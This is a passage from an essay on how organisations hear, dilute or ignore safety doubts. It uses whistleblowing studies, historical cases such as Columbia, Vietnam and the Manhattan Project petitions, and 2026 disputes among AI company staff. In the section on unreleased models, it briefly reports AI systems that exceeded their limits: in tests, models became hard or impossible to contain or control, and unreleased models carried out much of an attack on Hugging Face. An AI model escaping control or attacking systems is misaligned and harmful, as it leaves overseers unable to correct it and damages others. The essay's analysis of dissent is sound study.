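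People at AI companies face similar conflicts. A researcher may not want to criticise a safety report that a friend stayed up late to finish, or she may want to stop that friend from approving a dangerous model. She may worry that her doubts would help a competitor if they leaked, or that a disaster would ruin the company. If the company's stated purpose is to make AI safe, she may think that a delay would let someone less careful take the lead, or that releasing an unsafe model would defeat that purpose.

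### Fairness, loyalty and reporting a colleague

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, ran five online studies of how people weigh loyalty against fairness when deciding whether to report someone. They first asked 83 people how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The more people valued fairness over loyalty, the more willing they were to report. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in willingness.

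The researchers then tried to change the preference by having 142 people write short essays, half on why it is more important to be fair than loyal and half on the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to report averaged 4.98 in the fairness group and 4.47 in the loyalty group. The essays made the most difference when the offender was a relative (4.44 versus 3.56) and almost none when the offender was a stranger. In a repeat with 151 people who thought the essay and the questions belonged to separate studies, the averages were 4.67 and 4.30.

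Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who reported the person rated fairness as a stronger influence than loyalty, while those who decided against it rated loyalty as stronger. Because people may revise their reasons afterwards, the final study examined a decision as people made it. In that study, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw a shoddy piece of work supposedly by the previous participant. The fairness group was more inclined to say that this participant had broken the rules and that the researchers should block them from future studies (4.36 against 3.72).

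None of the experiments had a group that wrote about neither value, so they can't show whether thinking about fairness encouraged reporting or thinking about loyalty discouraged it. The offences were also fairly clear, whereas a safety doubt doesn't usually accuse anyone of an offence. The results are most relevant when a doubt would sound like an accusation, such as when a close colleague has already certified the system.

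Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion, but the evidence about loyalty is weaker. In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analysed a 2010 survey that 42,020 US federal employees answered. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency. Of these, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act and 1,312 told nobody. Most of the rest told only friends, family, co-workers or someone they did not specify.

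Each extra point on a five-point scale of concern for people outside the organisation raised the odds of reporting wrongdoing by about 30 per cent. Each extra point on a four-point loyalty scale lowered the odds by about 12 per cent, but this link became statistically marginal once the researchers accounted for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Fear of reprisal predicted what employees said they would do in a hypothetical case, but not whether they had reported anything. Employees who worried more about whether a case was serious enough to report, or whether they had enough proof, were less likely to have reported one.

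These people described their values after making their decision, and only 4 per cent of the wrongdoing involved a danger to public health or safety. The loyalty scale also combined worries about co-workers and about the agency's reputation, so the survey cannot separate the secretary's loyalty to the deputy head from her loyalty to the school.

Loyalty and fairness may not be opposites. Waytz and his colleagues suggest that people might report more readily if they saw reporting as a "larger loyalty" to society. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) describe the dilemma as a conflict between two loyalties, one to the person a report would hurt and one to the people it would help. In three studies with 929 people, they found that how abstractly people thought about the dilemma affected whistleblowing when loyalty was on their minds.

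### Why committed members may object most

The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed in 2008 that people who care strongly about a group are sometimes the most likely to challenge it. In his normative conflict model, a committed member who comes to believe that a norm (a shared expectation about how members should behave) is harming the group will try to change it, which Packer calls dissent. A less committed member is more likely to let it pass or drift away, which he calls disengagement. A manager can easily confuse the two, since a researcher who argues against a launch and one who has stopped attending the meetings are both failing to go along with it.

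Packer later tested this in experiments. Strongly committed members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. A 2009 paper listed by the Group Processes Lab reported that weakly committed members stayed silent about shared problems while strongly committed members spoke up. Some studies of employees, however, have found no link, or a negative one, between commitment and constructive rule-breaking. This is consistent with the model, which predicts dissent only when members think a norm is harmful. A devoted engineer who has never seen the worrying test results has no reason to object to the launch and may defend it more strongly than anyone else.

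Colleagues may not recognise an objection as loyal. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) notes that groups often condemn dissenters as traitors or assume they no longer care, although some object because they are deeply committed. The reaction may be harsher if outsiders are saying the same thing. In the experiments in *Social Identity and Dissent*, left- and right-leaning Israelis punished members of their own side more for breaking its norms when doing so matched the other side's position, and the strongest partisans punished this most. A researcher who wants to delay a model might meet similar hostility if campaigners against the company are demanding the same delay, though AI companies are not political camps.

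### Leaving, objecting and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the choices open to a dissatisfied member or customer. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change things, including through public protest. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, so they have a reason to try voice first. But managers have more reason to listen to people who could leave, so voice is usually strongest when members could leave but haven't yet.

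Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman gave the example of parents who move their children from a declining state school to a private one. The parents who care most about education tend to leave first, so the school loses the people most likely to have complained. Those parents still live in a town with a poor school. When an organisation affects everybody, people who leave are still affected by what it does, and a member may stay for fear that it would behave even worse without her.

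A researcher who believes her employer's models endanger the public is still exposed to that danger after she resigns. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, partly over safety. They created a company that could do things differently, but their departure also left OpenAI with fewer internal critics and a new competitor. No one can say whether OpenAI would have been more careful if they had stayed.

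### Groupthink

People often blame groupthink when a close-knit group makes a terrible decision. Montgomery College's *Groupthink* traces the word to the journalist William H. Whyte in 1952. The psychologist Irving Janis developed it into a theory in the 1970s, using cases such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In his account, members of a cohesive group avoid testing ideas critically to preserve harmony. They censor themselves, pressure anyone who objects, and mistake silence for agreement.

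Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly and Thompson had identified the problem and argued about it openly, until their own managers excluded them from the decision. This conflicts with a communication textbook from Macmillan, which suggests that a more receptive group might have drawn out problems the engineers couldn't quite identify. The textbook calls the launch a classic example of groupthink, but Mason's remark to Lund about changing hats fits Janis's description better than the engineers' conduct does, because it put pressure on the one manager who had presented the case against launching.

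Many of the scientists at Ford's swine flu meeting kept quiet because they assumed he had already decided. That assumption can keep people quiet even if they don't care about harmony, so their silence isn't clear evidence of groupthink either.

Ray Aldag, a management scholar who has published on groupthink, wrote in a reader's comment on a Wall Street Journal article that there is "virtually no properly-executed research" supporting Janis's model, and much that refutes it. A comment is weak evidence by itself, but Aldag knows the subject, and Janis's method has an obvious problem. Janis looked mainly at famous decisions whose outcomes he already knew, so he could not show how often equally cohesive groups decide well. People certainly censor themselves and pressure objectors, but the claim that closeness causes them to do so is less well supported.

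### Staying quiet to remain effective

Janis recommended that leaders ask someone to play devil's advocate against the group's preferred plan. James Thomson had already seen how that could fail. He worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) he tried to explain why so many officials who doubted the war had so little effect on it.

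When George Ball, the under-secretary of state, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They periodically invited him to speak, and the war continued to escalate. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. President Lyndon Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters and admitted that he had enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

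Thomson's "effectiveness trap" helps explain why such people stay. An official's main asset is a reputation for being effective, which depends on training, style and connections. Opposing a popular policy puts that reputation at risk, so the official gives way on this issue to have influence on later ones. Resigning would end even a small chance of preventing something bad. Thomson noticed the same reasoning in senior men whose wealth and place in history were already secure. Superiors also found the doubters useful because they were good at calming critics of the war. One of Thomson's colleagues, a doubter who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working time on public relations. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

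Saving influence can still be sensible. Suppose a researcher who objects now has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 100 units of harm, an expected benefit of 10. Objecting would also end her influence, and she expects a later decision where objecting would have a 30 per cent chance of preventing 200 units of harm, an expected benefit of 60. If the chance that she will actually object then is w, the expected benefit of waiting is 60w, so she should wait only if w is greater than one in six.

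Her own record is some evidence about w. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate a probability from a few trials, gives something that has not happened in n attempts a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of happening on the next one. If she has already let five suitable occasions pass, that chance is one in seven, which is too low to justify waiting. Applying the rule would be unfair if the earlier occasions were trivial, but she should be able to say why they were.

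The argument for staying quiet is hard to refute because private influence leaves few traces, even when it prevents a disaster. A staff member with safety doubts can make the argument testable by writing down, before the results arrive, which result would make her object, and giving a dated copy to someone she trusts. A year later, she could look for a decision that changed because she stayed, such as a release condition that was absent from the first draft. A domesticated dissenter would fail this test if colleagues always listened politely and then did what they had planned.

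Thomson wrote as a participant who had left the government and opposed its policy, and he conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. His essay shows that feeling influential is poor evidence of influence, but not that staying was wrong. This matters for the AI staff who told Gladstone in 2024 that they feared losing their influence.

### How private agreement becomes public

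Everyone in a group may share a doubt while each waits for others to state it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person joins in. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

Suppose ten researchers all agree with a letter asking their company to delay a model, but each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must sign before they will. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 signs first, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1. That makes two signatures, so the next researcher signs, and this continues until all ten have signed.

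If one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still signs, but each of the other nine is waiting for at least two signatures, so nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the number of signatures has fallen from ten to one. An executive would think the whole team had revolted in the first case and might dismiss a lone malcontent in the second, even though the two teams agree equally strongly with what the letter asks for.

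Exit can have the same effect. If the researcher with a threshold of 1 has already resigned in protest, the letter again stops at one signature. This is a small example of Hirschman's worry, since the early objectors may be the people the rest were waiting to follow.

The result depends on people watching one another without being able to make an agreement. If a trusted colleague privately asked the nine who were waiting, "Would you sign if everybody else did?", all of them would say yes, and the ten could publish the letter together. An alarming event can also break the deadlock. If it lowered each positive threshold in the stuck group by one, two people would follow the first, and the rest would then join in turn. A sudden wave of objections might therefore come from an example, new evidence or both. Thresholds are hard to measure beforehand, so it is easy to explain almost any wave afterward.

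### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

The July 2026 staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" let employees at rival companies find out how many others shared their concern. Counts of signatories range from more than 1,000 to more than 1,300. Signing carried little risk, so employees' thresholds for signing were probably low.

Jacob Coxon took a greater risk when he announced his resignation on X on 8 September, after three years working on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were caught in a race to get there first because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

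Coxon was describing loyalty to a mission. People who fear AI more than most may work hardest to build it if they think their own company is the safest. That belief could be correct, but it gives them a reason to continue after almost any bad result unless they decide in advance what would show that their company was no longer the safest.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Two colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said in a personal capacity that employees in more senior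 roles were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Others soon spoke out too. The Irish Times reports that Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and that Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Because so many spoke within four days, Coxon's example seems to have affected the timing, though it probably did not create the concern. Staff at several companies had been meeting since the Hugging Face breach in July to discuss what to do, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Coxon said the breach had heightened his fears, but he described his decision as mostly a gradual emotional process that eventually "kind of snapped".

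Two days after he resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that some workers might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage. A coalition could help with the problem in Granovetter's model by letting people find out privately who would join them. It could also help its members escape the effectiveness trap if they agreed on a condition for acting. It is too early to judge whether this coalition has changed any decision.

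Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely accepted safety standards. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower improvement in AI's capabilities. The executives agreed with much of what their employees were saying, but it is easier to agree that the industry should slow down than to hold back one's own model. The companies also feared that agreeing among themselves to pause could break competition law.

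### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

Some employees have more influence than their rank suggests. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and shape company policy. Few people can do their work, and competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. The researchers have leverage because they can threaten to leave, which is Hirschman's point about exit.

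Curi gives examples of what this power may have achieved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said OpenAI ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Other sources said executives were also responding to a political backlash and had come to regard some regulation as inevitable.

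All these explanations could be partly true. The examples are better evidence that people have used their influence than a private assurance would be, because they involve actual decisions. But those decisions concern political donations and laws, and they do not show that a researcher's objection has stopped a release.

The power is also unevenly spread. Companies pay the highest salaries to people who make models more capable, so a junior employee who tests for dangers may have the best evidence but little leverage. She may need a famous colleague to raise her concern. Even prominent researchers could lose their leverage if AI systems learned to do more of their work. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared, which suggests the company's tolerance already had limits.

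### Doubts about models that nobody outside can use

The July letter and most of the September statements were about AI in general, but the doubts Mills reported on 24 November bore much more directly on release decisions. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to restrict future models to internal use.

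Some sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and employees at several companies said their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. These employees' accounts and Marks's statement in September that senior staff were the most worried can both be true. An executive can fear a catastrophe within ten years and still underestimate how serious a model's behavior was in last week's test. "Senior employee" also covers many people who don't decide on releases.

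An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its delayed training run. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough in its safety, and that it would resist pressure from business and politicians. However, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the coverage included no response from executives to the specific charge that they would put profits first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public should hear from the employees directly.

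The sources were unnamed, and some worked outside the two companies. Two dozen people are enough to show that a serious dispute exists, but not what share of several thousand employees agree with them. The report also doesn't show that anyone suppressed their doubts. The models were still unreleased, and Mills's sources said the companies were struggling to make them safe enough. This is consistent with managers listening to doubts, but also with managers waiting for a competitor to move first.

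Anthropic's spokesperson made a good point about the proposal for internal use: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models carried out much of the attack on Hugging Face. Staff who persuaded a company to cancel a public launch but let it use the same model throughout its own research might prevent misuse by customers but barely reduce the danger of losing control.

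## How internal channels soften, delay or lose a doubt

In most organisations, a doubt that someone raises passes through several people before it reaches anyone who can stop a release. Each of them can leave out part of it without lying.

At the school, the secretary finally tells the caretaker about the soot above her heater. On Friday afternoon he writes a note saying that the flames have been yellow all week, there is soot on the office wall, the vents look too small, and someone should measure the carbon monoxide today. The note doesn't mention one teacher's afternoon headaches, because she has never told him about them. The only trace of them is in the first-aid book, where she has signed for painkillers four days in a row.

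The caretaker sends the note to the deputy head, who looks after the building and also installed the heaters. The deputy reads it on Monday, and a recorded date of receipt would show the delay. He then e-mails the head to say that the caretaker has raised ventilation again and would like a meter. He leaves out the soot, the flames and the word "today", which anyone could see by comparing the e-mail with the note, if he kept it. The head adds "minor heating matters in hand" to the monthly report for the governors, between a blocked gutter and the cost of the boiler. A list of open concerns, with the name of the person who must answer each, would show that nobody has answered this one. On Wednesday the chair of governors agrees to keep the heaters until Easter. She doesn't know that she has overruled a doubt, which would be clear from minutes that recorded what she had read and her reasons.

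### How 8 per cent becomes 1 per cent

Risk estimates can shrink in the same way. In a hypothetical company, a researcher puts the chance that a new model will cause serious harm at 8 per cent. Her team leader thinks she is always too cautious and writes 4 per cent. The head of safety assumes that team leaders exaggerate to protect themselves, and writes 2 per cent. A vice-president allows for the researcher's well-known caution and tells the chief executive that the risk is 1 per cent.

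In the earlier example, a three-day hold was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 1.8 per cent. The chief executive could apply that rule correctly to the figure they received and still release the model, even though the earlier figures of 8, 4 and 2 per cent would all have justified the hold. No manager's change looked outrageous, because few people can say with confidence why a risk is 8 per cent and not 4.

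Some correction may be fair. If the researcher's past fears came true only half as often as she predicted, halving her estimate once would improve it. The managers' mistake was to correct for much the same caution three times, without knowing about the earlier corrections. A report that kept the original figure, its author, and the reason for each change would let the chief executive see the repeated corrections and go back to 4 per cent.

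Risk estimates can also grow as they move up a hierarchy, as the estimated danger of swine flu did in 1976. People tend to pass on the version that supports what they already want to do, and in an urgent deployment that is usually the one that shows a smaller risk.

Keil, Smith and colleagues note in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* that when a large project goes wrong, senior managers may take weeks, months or even years to become fully aware of it.

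### The deaf effect

Sometimes a decision-maker receives a warning in time but disregards it. Researchers who study failing software projects call this the deaf effect. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006) reports a role-playing experiment in which people were willing to cut back a troubled project if they thought the bad news was relevant. Whether they thought so depended on the credibility and gender of the person reporting it.

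*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants tended to ignore bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job did not include reporting it. They judged such a message less relevant and the project less risky, which led them to carry on. Men saw less risk than women and were more willing to take it, so they were more likely to ignore the warning. Cuellar's 2009 dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, adds that decision-makers also disregard warnings more often when they overestimate their control over events or think the setting is highly political.

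A small group of researchers did much of this work, and their participants were role-playing decisions about software. None of the participants had promised real investors a launch date, so the experiments can't show how strong the effect would be in a real release decision. But the mechanism is believable because it begins with the sensible habit of judging a warning partly by its source. An executive who receives forty warnings a month can't investigate them all, and the source of a warning is evidence of its quality.

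The habit works badly for safety doubts, because the person who notices a fault often isn't the one whose job is to report it. The school caretaker isn't a gas engineer, and at an AI company, a researcher studying something else may be the first to see a model behave strangely. An executive could allow for this by asking what she would do if the same message had come from the head of safety.

### The requests to photograph Columbia's wing

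The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers who reviewed the film the next morning had never seen so large a piece hit so late in a launch, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses e-mails, logs, recordings and interviews to reconstruct what followed, and counts three separate requests for images.

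Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the film, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, for pictures of the shuttle in orbit on 17 January. Four days later Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration in Houston, about getting pictures because White's employees were worried. That same day the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike, agreed that its co-chairman, Rodney Rocha, should also ask for them. He told Paul Shack, a manager in his engineering department, by e-mail that without better images the team's answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

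No mission manager was directing the team, so Rocha sent the request through his department's chain of command instead of the mission's. Managers therefore took it as something the engineers would like to have, when the team thought the flight needed it.

On the morning of 22 January, Hale called a Defense Department representative, and within an hour the military was working out how to take the pictures. Austin, who had made a similar call the day before, told Linda Ham about both calls. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. She asked three senior colleagues and a flight director whether they had a "requirement" for images, but never asked the Debris Assessment Team. All four said no, and NASA cancelled the request 90 minutes after making it.

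Ham had reasons for not pursuing the pictures. Turning the shuttle to take them would have interrupted its experiments, and according to someone's notes, she said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Foam had hit earlier shuttles without disaster. Calvin Schomburg, whom managers regarded as an expert on the heat shield, told them that any damage would only need repair after landing. But his expertise was in the shield's tiles, and the front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. Managers also assumed that the pictures would be poor, although nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph.

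*Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, a newspaper article by Wald and Schwartz (2003), reported that the breakdown had left Ham, the team's leader, unaware of the three requests. She said publicly that she had not known the Debris Assessment Team wanted images. According to the board, however, she knew that somebody did, and she tried to find out who had authorised the request but did not find out why it had been made. The board criticised managers for asking "Who's requesting the photos?" instead of assessing the request's merits. People in the deaf-effect experiments also judged a message by whether its sender had the right job.

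The engineers misread the cancellation as a final answer to their own request. A contractor manager had told their other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what the phrase meant, most shrugged. The engineers had to prove that they needed the pictures, which they could not do without the pictures themselves, so the burden of proof had reversed, as it had before Challenger.

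That day Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". It cited the NASA posters that read, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because, he told investigators, he did not want to jump the chain of command. A NASA spokesman gave a slightly different account to the Los Angeles Times (2003), in which Rocha addressed the draft to more than a dozen officials, gave a printout to a supervisor, and held back from sending it more widely because of its tone. Both accounts could be true, and in either case the plainest statement of the doubt never reached Ham's team.

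The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to try to get the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought managers had made up their minds and would not change them without definitive data. Conte and a colleague raised the matter anyway with a flight director, Leroy Cain, who checked with another manager and wrote, "I consider it to be a dead issue."

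### Forty minutes cut to three

The Debris Assessment Team presented its analysis on 24 January to so many engineers that some stood in the hallway. Its computer model, Crater, had predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The team discounted that result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces of debris. The team believed the foam was 640 times larger than those pieces (the board later estimated 400), but mentioned this only at the bottom of a slide whose title described the test data as conservative.

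The briefing took 40 minutes. Ham's team met later that morning and discussed the foam as its third topic. Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room, summarised the analysis in about three minutes and showed no charts. He said there was a lot of uncertainty about the foam's size and where it had hit. Ham asked whether "no burn-through" meant no catastrophic damage, only some tiles to replace, and McCormack said it did. Nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes of the meeting did not mention the foam.

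Favourable results also reached more people than worrying ones. Bob Daugherty, an engineer at another NASA centre, simulated landings with two flat tyres in case heat had entered the wheel well. He shared the worst scenario only with his own managers and a few engineers in Houston, but his favourable results went to a much wider group that included Rocha.

The engineers had not, however, told managers that the shuttle was in danger. Their analysis found no threat to the flight, and on 26 January Rocha himself reported that the last case predicted no burn-through. He also complained that Ham had probably been left thinking the work was finished when it was not, and McCormack corrected this at the next meeting. As the conclusion passed up to managers, they mainly lost sight of how unreliable it was. The board describes information getting "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, so that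 a weak signal can be lost altogether.

Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. Furniss, reporting the board chairman's testimony to Congress that spring, noted that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. At the board's request, NASA later examined a repair in orbit, which it rated high risk, and a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, whose crew would have faced the same danger from foam. NASA calculated that Columbia's crew could have made their supplies last until 15 February.

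The pictures would have been worthless if nothing could be done about a damaged wing, but managers claimed this without asking engineers to examine repair or rescue. A note explaining the cancellation to the team that wanted the pictures would have given those engineers something specific to dispute.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

In 1945 some scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the secret Manhattan Project, tried to influence how the United States would use the atomic bomb they had helped to build. A committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished its report on 11 June. *The Franck Report*, as it became known, warned of a nuclear arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb before using it on a city.

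Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it is uncertain whether Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, ever saw it. The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had already recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. On 16 June the committee's Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel acknowledged that some scientists preferred a purely technical demonstration, because they wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Its report therefore contained only a short summary of the case for a demonstration, not the Franck committee's full argument. Rabinowitch later remembered a "soundproof wall".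 A scientist could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, he said, but never got a reaction.

Szilard then drafted *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), addressed to Harry Truman and dated 17 July. He argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the United States had published the terms it would impose and Japan had refused to surrender. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him, or 70 by another count. The petition was more a moral objection than a safety doubt, but it had to go through the same kind of channel.

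Szilard gave the petition to the physicist Arthur Compton, who had sat on the Science Panel. Compton passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, at least 15 days after the petition's date and after the order to use the bomb had gone out. Stimson's assistant filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, 20 days after the petition's date.

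Groves was seriously concerned about secrecy, since a careless petition could have revealed the project to the enemy. He also disliked Szilard, who questioned everything in an organisation that demanded compliance. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves and the military made every effort to keep the petition from Truman. Secrecy was a good reason to keep it out of the newspapers, but Truman already knew about the bomb, and a courier could have carried the petition to him as securely as any other secret paper.

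Truman would probably have gone ahead anyway, because his senior advisers and the most eminent scientists they had consulted supported using the bomb. Prompt delivery would still have let him ask why 70 people who had worked on it disagreed. The case also shows why the receipt of a warning should be recorded. Both documents survive in the archives, but there is no reliable evidence that Stimson read the Franck Report, a question that a signed receipt would have settled.

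### Heard politely and discounted

Groves kept an objector away from the president, whereas George Ball's colleagues let him speak against the Vietnam War and then discounted what he said. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. He opens his essay by noting that much the same small group had run American policy from the start of the Kennedy administration into the fifth year of Johnson's. In a group that changed so little, Ball's colleagues would soon have been able to predict his objections.

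Listeners learn very little from an objection they could have predicted. Suppose that 4 per cent of a company's releases are dangerous. One reviewer objects to 90 per cent of the dangerous releases and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Her objection raises the chance that a release is dangerous from 4 to about 43 per cent. Another reviewer also objects to 90 per cent of the dangerous releases, but to 80 per cent of the safe ones. His objection raises the chance only to about 4.5 per cent. Both reviewers catch the same share of dangerous releases, but an executive would learn almost nothing from the mere fact that the second reviewer is worried.

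The executive would be wrong to stop at those percentages. They measure how often the reviewer objects, but his evidence this time may be new. A colleague who greets him with a joke about his usual speech has judged his objection before hearing it.

Minutes can reveal domestication if they show the same reviewer objecting at every meeting, with no reply to his evidence and no action assigned to anyone. The reviewer can make his objections more informative by recording which releases he would approve and what result would change his mind about this one. If he can't name any such result, his colleagues have some excuse for discounting him.

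### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

An internal channel is hardest to use when the complaint is about the person who controls it. In 2022 and 2023 a non-profit board governed OpenAI and could dismiss Sam Altman, but its members relied heavily on him for information about the company. Much of what is known about the board's dispute with Altman comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed in 2024, which went to trial in the spring of 2026.

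David Schizer, an expert witness on non-profit organisations, said that a non-profit board doesn't manage the organisation but selects and evaluates its chief executive, and may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) notes that Schizer was giving his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. OpenAI staff had thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, so forgetting to brief the board might have been merely careless.

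The dispute over safety approvals is more serious. In her book *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner asked for the documents and found an approval for only one. Microsoft had also begun testing GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and a director learned of it only when an employee stopped them in a hallway after a board meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. No one has shown that the test hurt anybody, but the directors could not have weighed its risks because nobody had told them about it.

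Senior staff were meanwhile complaining in private. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, thought about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her, and that it was based on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty and candour, more than on any one action.

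In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a long memo for OpenAI's independent directors and sent it in a form that would disappear once read. He feared that Altman would make the complaints go away if he heard of them. Much of the evidence had come from Murati, and Sutskever conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

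The complaints reached the directors, who had the power to act and did. But the directors had kept the matter so quiet that employees could not judge the decision, and they had not given Altman a chance to answer the specific charges. Secrecy protected Sutskever at first, but it later left the board unable to defend its decision.

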